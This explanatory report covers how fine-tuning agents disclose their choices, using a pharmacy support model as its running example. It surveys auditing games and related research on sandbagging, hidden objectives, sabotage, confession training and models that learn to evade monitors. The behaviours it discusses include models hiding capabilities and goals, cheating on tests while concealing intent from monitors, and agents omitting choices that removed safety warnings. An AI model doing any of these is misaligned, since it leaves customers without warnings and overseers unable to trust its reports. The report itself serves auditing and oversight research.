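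The questions should include cases where the stated reason and the suspected one would lead to different behavior. For example, the pharmacy might stock an allergy tablet that causes as much drowsiness as the popular one but hardly sells. If the stated reason is the real one, the agent should treat both tablets alike. If the memo was the real reason, the agent might warn every customer about the unpopular tablet but only drivers about the popular one.

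The predictions should come from a second agent because a model tends to defend its own work. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that saw its own earlier answer was more likely to keep it. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, this bias disappeared, and the model changed its answer about as often when it saw the earlier one (33.2%) as when it didn't (31.3%).

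No one seems to have published results from using any of these tests on an agent's fine-tuning decisions. The tests also need many runs, so the pharmacy would probably reserve them for the few decisions that most affect what customers hear.

### Whether the list is useful if the reasons are wrong

Some would argue that a disclosure with unfaithful reasons is worse than no disclosure, because a plausible reason makes a choice look well thought out. Once the head of support has read that the agent wanted to avoid sounding preachy, she is less likely to ask what else the agent had read.

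But she can judge most choices without knowing why the agent made them. For example, she can decide from the two sets of sample answers whether every hay-fever customer should hear about drowsiness, because that depends on the customers and the tablets. A list of choices can also reveal a slant, even without the agent's reasons. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a program that saw a description of each immigration analysis, but not its result, could usually tell whether the effect was positive. Given one positive and one negative analysis, it would rank the positive one higher about 92% of the time.

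The second view seems stronger, provided the list also covers what the agent tried and dropped. The reviewers in that work had an accurate summary of each reported analysis, and they passed most of these analyses because the summary left out the other 99 that the agent had tried. For the pharmacy, the list therefore has to include every version of the generator prompt as well as the checkpoints.

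False reasons can still do harm. To limit it, the log can hide each reason until the head of support has decided, just as it can hide the agent's choice, and can label the reason as untested. Better still, the agent can write its reason as a prediction, such as "If the instruction hadn't mentioned preachiness, I would have warned everyone." The prediction may be just as wrong as the original wording, but 30 short runs would show whether it is.

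## Exercises in which a fine-tuning job is secretly slanted

An agent that wanted to mislead the head of support could also write such a prediction, choosing one she would never think to test. Logs, datasheets and stated reasons all rely on the agent to some extent, so disclosure is weakest when the agent doesn't cooperate. Researchers study how reviewers cope without that cooperation by preparing models with a slant, a behaviour they don't tell the reviewers about, and asking the reviewers to find it.

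### How an exercise works

One team prepares several models or fine-tuning jobs, some slanted and some clean. Another team examines them without knowing which are which, and a referee who has the answers scores the result. Suppose reviewers examine 20 jobs, half of them slanted:

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Slanted jobs that the reviewers flagged | 8 of 10 |
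| False-alarm rate | Clean jobs that the reviewers flagged | 1 of 10 |
| Correct identification | Slanted jobs where they named the actual slant | 5 of 10 |

A reviewer who flags every job will detect every slant, so the detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Identifying the slant also matters, because an operator can't fix it without knowing what it is.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), reviewers looked for models that were sandbagging, or hiding how capable they were. To win, the reviewers had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging, be no more than 50% confident that any clean one was, and give evidence that the referee could follow. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three clean ones, which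 had harmless oddities that looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

One team and five models are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. But the false alarms are a warning for anyone reading a disclosure, since most fine-tuned models probably have some harmless quirk that nobody intended.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning jobs

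If the pharmacy's agent stopped cooperating, the head of support would still have the training data, the old model and the new one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests what another agent can do with these three things. The paper is about customers who might use a company's fine-tuning service to remove a model's safeguards.

Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read training examples, ask both models the same question, and run a set of 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the data. At the end of each audit, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, with its evidence. The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones. They set the cutoff so that the agent would flag only 1% of the audits of harmless jobs.

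| What the auditing agent could use | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| The training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and Python code | 56.2% |

The training data was the most useful source because the agent could use it to decide what to ask. Several of the harmful models behaved normally on the standard requests and showed the problem only when the agent followed a clue from the data. The head of support's 100 questions about dangerous mixtures have the same advantage over general chat, since someone chose them with a particular failure in mind.

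The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks, because a 1% false-alarm rate allows one false alarm in 100 audits, and those 100 audits covered only five harmless jobs. When Egler and colleagues removed the Python code and left everything else alone, detection fell to 4.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two versions were almost equal, at 59.5% and 60.1%. The drop most likely happened because one or two more harmless audits scored very high and raised the cutoff.

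The agent did worst on a job that used subliminal learning, described earlier, in which the data shows no sign of the trait. It also gave high risk scores to some jobs meant to be harmless, sometimes with good reason. For example, a model trained on a low-resource language had occasionally stopped refusing harmful requests. The agent also rated a job about proteins and disease as risky because it mistook the data for false medical information, and it could easily make the same mistake with a pharmacy's data.

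Pooling audits greatly improved detection. In one version, another agent read ten finished audits of the same job and then ran its own investigation. Using only the data and questions to both models, it detected 49.4% of the harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent working alone. An ordinary audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so even ten audits are cheap by comparison.

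But the risk score measured how dangerous a model was under AI developers' safety policies. A support model that leaves out the danger of mixing wine with opioids would still refuse to help with weapons, so it might score 1 or 2. To catch the omission, the pharmacy would have to give the auditing agent its four approved rules and ask how far the new model departs from them. Nobody seems to have published detection rates for that task.

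### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to identify it. Three succeeded. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team that could only question the model through an API failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded. That fits the results from the fine-tuning audits, though with only four teams, the difference could also be due to skill.

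People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that can play it repeatedly. An agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools (tools that examine a model's internal activity) solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early guess. When an outer program ran many such agents and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Searching the training data by meaning and examining the model's internals were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so it may do worse on others.

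Researchers gave a different agent an easier task by telling it which behaviour to look for. It had to build a test that separated models with the behaviour from models without it, and it succeeded in 88% of runs. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but the gap between 42% and 88% suggests that working out what to look for is the hard part. So even dishonest disclosure could help if it gives reviewers more chances to notice something suspicious.

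### Which tools helped on AuditBench

A single hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore prepared 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. All the models resist admitting their behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

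| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text that the agent writes | About 35% |
| Text completion with many openings written by another model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations (Petri) | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion helped only when other software ran it for the agent. When the agent had to run the tool itself, it never tried it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those.

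Tools that read the model's internals helped on some of the easier models, but none matched the best prompting tools. Even the introspection adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, which needs the weights, scored 59% on these models, barely better than text completion.

Success also depended on the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent sometimes misinterpreted good evidence. When the Petri summaries correctly described a model as becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent took this for flattery. An auditor at the pharmacy could likewise report that answers had become shorter and miss the important change, which was that the warnings had gone.

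Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so the benchmark measures only identification and can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. The agent's tools also didn't include the training data, which was very useful in the other exercises.

Getting more access to a model's internals isn't always worth an auditor's effort. Goyal and colleagues varied that access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing program in three tasks. More queries and a larger program helped most in measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, while access to the internals was decisive in detecting that someone had swapped a model's real answer for another. Two of the three tasks used very small models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a pharmacy that uses a model through a company's API could reasonably start by running more queries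 instead of demanding the weights.

### Combining software with a human reader

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one researcher two hours and an automated auditing agent to judge five models. Three of the models sometimes sabotaged work at Anthropic and made no special effort to hide it. The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the three.

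The agent had in fact noticed the others. It had produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but the software dropped that evidence when it condensed the notes into a summary. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. When the head of support audits her model, she should likewise read the ten worst answers before looking at the average.

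Subtler cases are much harder to detect. In an exercise at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, human auditors with full research records did little better than chance, and the best AI models probably did somewhat better (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026). Slanted analyses also passed review in the experiment with assigned beliefs, so a complete record doesn't guarantee that a reader will notice the problem.

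### Why most flags may be false

In these exercises, a large share of the models are slanted. If slanted jobs are rare in practice, even a good auditor will mostly flag clean ones. Let *s* be the share of jobs that are slanted, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of flagged jobs that are slanted = *ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

Take an auditor with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, and suppose 1% of jobs are slanted. Out of 10,000 jobs:

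| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 80 of the 575 flagged jobs, about 14%, are slanted. The auditor is still useful, because a flag raises the chance that a job is slanted from 1% to about 14%, and no flag lowers it to 0.2%.

Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more slanted jobs. The auditing agent with 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms would miss nearly half of the slanted jobs, but about 36% of the jobs it flagged would actually be slanted.

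The 1% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. Slants may be far more common if we also count accidental ones, such as the careless phrase filter. If the rate were 20%, the auditor with 80% detection and 5% false alarms would be right about four flags in five.

### What a reviewer can do with a flag

A flag with a 14% chance of being right is a good reason to look again, but not to accuse anyone. The pharmacy can keep using the old model during the second check, so the delay does little harm.

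The obvious next step is a second audit. If its errors were independent of the first audit's, it would flag 64 of the 80 slanted jobs and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so a job flagged twice would have a 72% chance of being slanted. In practice the errors won't be independent, because an auditor that mistook medical data for misinformation once will probably do so again. The second audit should therefore use a different method, or at least a different model.

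Running many audits and acting on any positive result would multiply the false alarms, as with the tests of harmless files. *Distill to Detect* (2026) points out that a single positive audit may reflect a real bias, a harmless tendency or an accident of that conversation, so it counts how many separate audits find the same preference. Seven audits out of ten that all mention missing warnings would be far more convincing than seven that each report something different.

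The head of support can then test the claim by asking the old and new models new questions, as in the comparison described earlier. If she finds a real change that the agent didn't disclose, someone other than the agent should look for the cause.

She may not need to settle the question before repairing the model. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The pharmacy could restore the deleted warnings and retrain from the old model, which takes three hours and does no harm if the flag was false. Unrelated training is not a substitute, since a small model in *Distill to Detect* kept its hidden preference after further training on mathematics, and 28 of 30 audits still found it.

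### Slants that nobody intended

All these exercises used behaviours deliberately trained into a model, but the pharmacy's most likely problem is an accident. This difference could make the published detection rates too high or too low.

The detection rates in these exercises may be too high, because training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that a behaviour that emerges more diffusely would be harder to find. The rates may also be too low, because nobody is trying to hide an accidental slant. Taylor and colleagues note that their models may be harder to catch than ones that went wrong by mistake, and an agent that made an honest error would leave the phrase filter in its scripts for anyone to read.

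A tool's score at finding planted slants also depends partly on how the test models were made. *How to train your model organism* compared 19 models with planted quirks and found that one interpretability tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The paper also tested models whose medical answers were biased by the patient's gender, age or race, which is close to what could go wrong at a pharmacy. An auditing agent's success at finding those biases again varied with how well the model had kept its other qualities.

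Unintended slants pose a different difficulty, because nobody has a known answer to check findings against. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) examined how an open post-training recipe changed whom models believe when they check facts. Three apparent findings from earlier stages of the project failed further testing. One problem was that training also shifted the models' reactions to meaningless details. Their reaction to an emoji in the poster's favourite colour changed by as much as their reaction to the poster's job.

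The paper recommends also measuring changes linked to several irrelevant details, and counting an effect only if it clearly exceeds those changes. If the new support model seems to warn older customers less often than the old one did, the head of support should also check how much the warnings changed for customers who mention a favourite colour. If they changed just as much, she has no evidence of a slant against older people.

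## Rewarding agents for good disclosure during training

The head of support can test whether the new model treats older customers differently, but she can't make the agent more forthcoming. The agent's developer might be able to do that by rewarding good disclosures during training. OpenAI has tried a similar method, which it calls confessions.

### A second answer with its own reward

In a confession, a model reports how well its last answer followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write them:

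1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way, for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
2. A new message asks the model for a confession. The model has to list everything the answer should have done, assess whether it did each of these things, and list any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate grader scores only the confession, for the completeness of the first list, the accuracy of the assessment and the coverage of the uncertainties.

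The two scores are separate, so if a model cheats on a test and then admits it, it keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

For the pharmacy, the list of ambiguities and judgement calls matters most. The agent could use it to report that it gave a drowsiness warning only to customers who mention driving.

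OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all answers, not just those with misbehaviour. If so, and if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, it failed to confess in about 9% of those.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

The confession grader makes mistakes too, so a model could learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to pay better. In their example, a model faces a hard programming task, with a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating earns more there. But a model that has cheated can easily show how it did so, and the grader then has only one claim to check. Suppose the grader accepts honest confessions 80% of the time and false ones 50% of the time:

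| | If the model is honest | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for the answer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward for the confession | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The 80% is only an illustration, and honesty wins with any figure above 50%.

OpenAI tested this argument by using a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as 12 words and then 18, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the count was wrong, and the grader got worse at spotting failures. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure.

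The argument is less convincing for omissions. A model that denies cheating has to defend a false claim, but the pharmacy's agent can leave its phrase filter out of a confession without claiming anything. Similarly, according to research that Anthropic published on lie detectors, a detector can judge only what a model asserts. To mark the agent down for the omission, the grader would have to find the filter in the files, which is much harder than checking a confession about it.

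### Choices the agent didn't notice

According to OpenAI, almost all the failed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its own mistake. Barak and colleagues add that because confessions have a rigid structure, an honest one may still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

Both limits apply when the agent doesn't notice that it made an interpretation choice. The pharmacy's agent thought its phrase filter would remove only lectures, so if a confession prompt asked whether it had followed rule 1, it would sincerely answer yes. It also wouldn't list the filter as an ambiguity, because it hadn't seen one. The head of support would get an honest confession but still wouldn't know that the filter had removed the warnings.

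The agent's written reasoning might reveal more, because it doesn't follow a fixed list of questions. Barak and colleagues compared confessions with written reasoning using OpenAI's monitorability tests, some of which measure whether a hint or bias influenced an answer. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. Barak and colleagues consider these tests a poor match for confessions, which are meant to report wrongdoing. But an agent influenced by a sales memo has broken no rule, so the tests fit the pharmacy case fairly well.

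The two sources can also work together. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind its replies can make monitoring more effective. So the head of support's question about what the agent deleted could produce useful evidence even if the reply is vague.

### What self-report training teaches

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 short conversations to admit its mistakes. In each conversation, the model answered a school-level question and then truthfully stated whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were correct and half were wrong.

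They then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only one airline's flights even though these cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential. Before the training, the model never admitted to the goal when questioned. Afterwards, it almost always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of tasks without a secret goal. It also revealed 28–100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

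The training worked only under certain conditions. When the researchers inserted the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secret goals. They also tried difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong, probably because it believed its wrong answers. Training it to call those answers false removed most of the benefit, but training it to call them true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it.

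A developer could easily make the same mistake with interpretation choices. Rewarding an agent for disclosing ambiguities it would otherwise miss may teach it to look harder, but probably won't make it more honest about the ones it already notices. The pharmacy needs an agent that both notices ambiguities and discloses them honestly, so a developer should measure the two separately.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to make models more honest in five settings. In one, a model followed coded instructions and denied knowing about them. The best training method used unrelated examples in which the model answered honestly although the prompt encouraged deception. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training the model to adopt a separate honest personality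 worked less well, which is some reason to doubt that a model learns to treat confessions as a separate context in which it doesn't lie.

These figures need some caution because *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) found that models trained to lie often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they state. This makes it hard to tell whether a method has made them honest.

Confession training may also have made OpenAI's model more thorough rather than more honest. If almost all the remaining failures come from confusion, there may never have been much lying to correct. Barak and colleagues found the clearest change in cases where the model had misbehaved. After training, it more often stated that the misbehaviour had broken an instruction, and was less often unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. A more careful model would change in the same way. Greater care would still help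 the head of support, because a careful agent is more likely to look through the deleted answers and find the 120 warnings.

### A reward for planted ambiguities

A confession grader doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI can add confessions to any kind of training task. But without one, the grader may overlook the same ambiguities as the agent. Planted ambiguities, described earlier as a way to measure completeness, would give the grader an answer key.

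The reward also has to discourage false entries. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no planted quirk confessed to a specific, bad-sounding goal, and the wording of the question largely determined the details. A simple reward for the pharmacy's agent would be:

reward = *D* − *cF*

Here *D* is the number of planted ambiguities that the agent discloses, *F* is the number of trivial or false entries, and *c* is the penalty for each of those. If an entry has a chance *q* of matching a planted ambiguity, including it changes the expected reward by *q* − *c*(1 − *q*). The agent gains by including it if:

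*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

Suppose a job has three planted ambiguities, and the agent can think of 27 possible entries. One has a 90% chance of matching a planted ambiguity, two have a 60% chance, four have 15% and the other 20 have 1%. The agent that earns the most reward would then behave like this:

| Penalty *c* | Includes an entry if its chance is above | Entries | Planted ambiguities disclosed, on average | Trivial or false entries, on average |
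|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 27 | 2.9 | 24.1 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the agent lists everything it can think of. With a penalty of 10, it discloses nothing, because even its best entry has an expected reward of 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1.

The choice between a penalty of 0.1 and 0.5 depends on how much the head of support is willing to read. At 0.1, the agent discloses 0.6 more planted ambiguities per job than at 0.5, but it also adds 3.4 more useless entries, or about six for each extra ambiguity. The extra entries are worth reading if the missing ambiguity could be about safety warnings, but not if all three ambiguities concern greetings. Weighting the ambiguities by importance, as in weighted recall, would let the reward reflect this difference.

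If the scorer counts real but unplanted choices as false entries, training will teach the agent to hide them. The scorer should check each unplanted entry against the files and apply no penalty if the choice is real and changes the model's answers. A false entry should carry a larger penalty than a trivial one, because it misinforms the head of support as well as wasting her time.

An agent can also earn reward with little effort by writing vague entries. "I adjusted the safety wording" could match several planted ambiguities but give her no useful information. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model trained on legal questions. If a score depends on surface features and abstaining isn't penalized, the best strategy is never to commit to an answer. After training, the model scored near the maximum on one such measure while getting almost every example wrong. The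 pharmacy's scorer can use the reader-prediction test described earlier to reject vague entries.

Nobody seems to have published results from training an agent on a reward like this. The table also relies on the agent judging its chances well, which it may not be able to do.

### When "nothing to report" is the safe answer

The developer will probably also want to train on real jobs, which have no answer key. A grader can check an ambiguity that the agent reports, but can't easily check a claim that there was nothing to report. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied rewards with this structure.

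In one task, a model had to judge whether a program contained a bug. If it claimed a bug, it had to supply an input on which the program failed, and it earned a reward *r* only if a checker confirmed the failure. If it called the program correct, it earned a reward *b* without any check. The model could therefore always earn *b* by calling a buggy program correct.

Let *p* be the chance that the checker accepts the model's evidence. An honest attempt earns *pr* on average and a bluff earns *b*, so training should favour honesty if:

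*pr* / *b* > 1

Results from experiments with small models on logic puzzles, code and school mathematics mostly fit this rule. No training run above the threshold ended with the model mostly bluffing. Runs below it usually collapsed into bluffing, unless the model improved quickly enough at finding evidence.

Rewarding honest reports too heavily caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 2, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

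For the pharmacy's agent, suppose a confirmed ambiguity earns 1 and the grader confirms 60% of the agent's reports when a job really does contain an ambiguity:

| Reward for "nothing to report" | *pr* / *b* | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | The agent stays silent |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | The agent discloses |
| 0.2 | 3 | The agent also reports ambiguities that don't exist |

The value of 3 comes from two small models that were looking for bugs, so invented ambiguities may appear at a quite different value for disclosures. But the table does show that a developer can't stop agents from staying silent just by raising the reward for disclosure.

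A developer also shouldn't judge such a run too early, because in runs just above the threshold, honesty first fell, nearly to zero on code, before it recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest giving a large reward for honest reports at first, then reducing it once the model has become better at them. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept a model at least 67% honest. When they trained the same model with the smaller reward from the start, its honesty fell to 4–15% and was at most 47% by the end.

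### The case against optimising disclosures

Rewarding disclosure could teach an agent to look candid without being candid. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported a similar problem when they penalised a coding agent for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough training, the agent stopped writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

Disclosures may be even easier for models to shape. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to follow rules such as answering a genetics question without the word "chromosome". Most of the models followed the rules in less than 10% of cases in their reasoning, but in 37.8–69.3% of cases in their final output. A disclosure is a final output, so an agent could probably adapt it to score well. It might learn to leave out the sales memo and admit two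 harmless choices in detail, which would make the report look frank.

An agent would find this easier if it knew how people assess it. OpenAI has seen an increase in what it calls metagaming, in which models reason about how people oversee them or score their work. OpenAI doesn't consider metagaming harmful in itself, but a model needs to do it before it can get around its monitors.

The later evidence on training against monitors is mixed. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that adding a lie detector to training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, had more success with a monitor that reads a coding model's internal activity as it writes. When they penalised cheating that the monitor detected, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the monitor stayed accurate. That result may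 not apply to disclosures, because a model can probably change a report more easily than its internal activity.

OpenAI also tested this problem by accident when it let graders see the chain of thought while training some of its models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company reports no clear loss of monitorability but can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis. A little pressure may therefore do no visible harm, but confession training applies pressure deliberately and throughout.

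Training on disclosures also spoils them as an independent measure, even if the agent never learns to deceive. If an agent discloses 64% of planted ambiguities before this training, that is reasonable evidence of how much it discloses in general. If it discloses 95% after training on planted ambiguities, it may only have learned to recognise the kinds that researchers plant.

### How a developer could limit the damage

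OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep the reward for the confession separate from the reward for the work. Baker and colleagues' agent had a reason to hide its intentions because revealing them lowered its reward. In confession training, an admission never lowers the reward for the work. The agent also can't gain by making strange choices just to have something to disclose, because the reward for the confession applies only to the confession.

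This separation could fail without anyone noticing. If a developer also trains the agent on operators' ratings, and operators give lower ratings when they have to read a long list of doubtful choices, disclosing those choices will lower the agent's reward. People or models that rate the finished work for training should therefore not see the disclosure.

Separate rewards also don't stop the agent from learning to fool the disclosure grader. To detect this, the developer needs tests that never affect the reward. It could train the agent on vague words and missing sentences, for example, and test it on conflicts between two documents. These are two results it might get:

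| | Before training | After training, result 1 | After training, result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses ambiguities of the kinds used in training | 64% | 95% | 95% |
| Discloses ambiguities of a new kind | 60% | 62% | 85% |

Result 1 would suggest that the agent has mostly learned to pass the test, while result 2 would suggest that it has become better at disclosing. The developer should also compare some of the trained models with their starting points, to catch undisclosed choices that nobody planted.

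The agent's reasoning can serve as another check if the developer keeps it out of the reward. OpenAI still aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and is working on better ways to prevent accidental grading. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also evaluates how well monitors can read a model's reasoning during training and before release. The grader for the pharmacy's agent would see the disclosure and the files but never the reasoning. If the reasoning mentions the sales memo and the disclosure doesn't, someone at the developer can spot the difference. They would have to avoid penalizing the agent for it, since that would put pressure on the reasoning.

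A developer could also leave the agent unchanged and train a copy of it to report on the agent's work. Li and colleagues tried this by questioning their trained model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The trained copy detected secret goals almost as well as when it reported on its own work but revealed fewer details. If the original model's instructions included an innocent cover story, the copy was also more likely to be misled.

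The arrangement does avoid a side effect of their training. When a user's request conflicted with a developer's instruction, the model's compliance with the developer fell from 72% to 61%. An agent with that weakness might ignore the pharmacy's rules more often, but a copy with the same weakness could do less harm because it only writes reports. The head of support would also get two reports, one from the copy and one from the untrained agent, and could ask about any choice that appears in only one.
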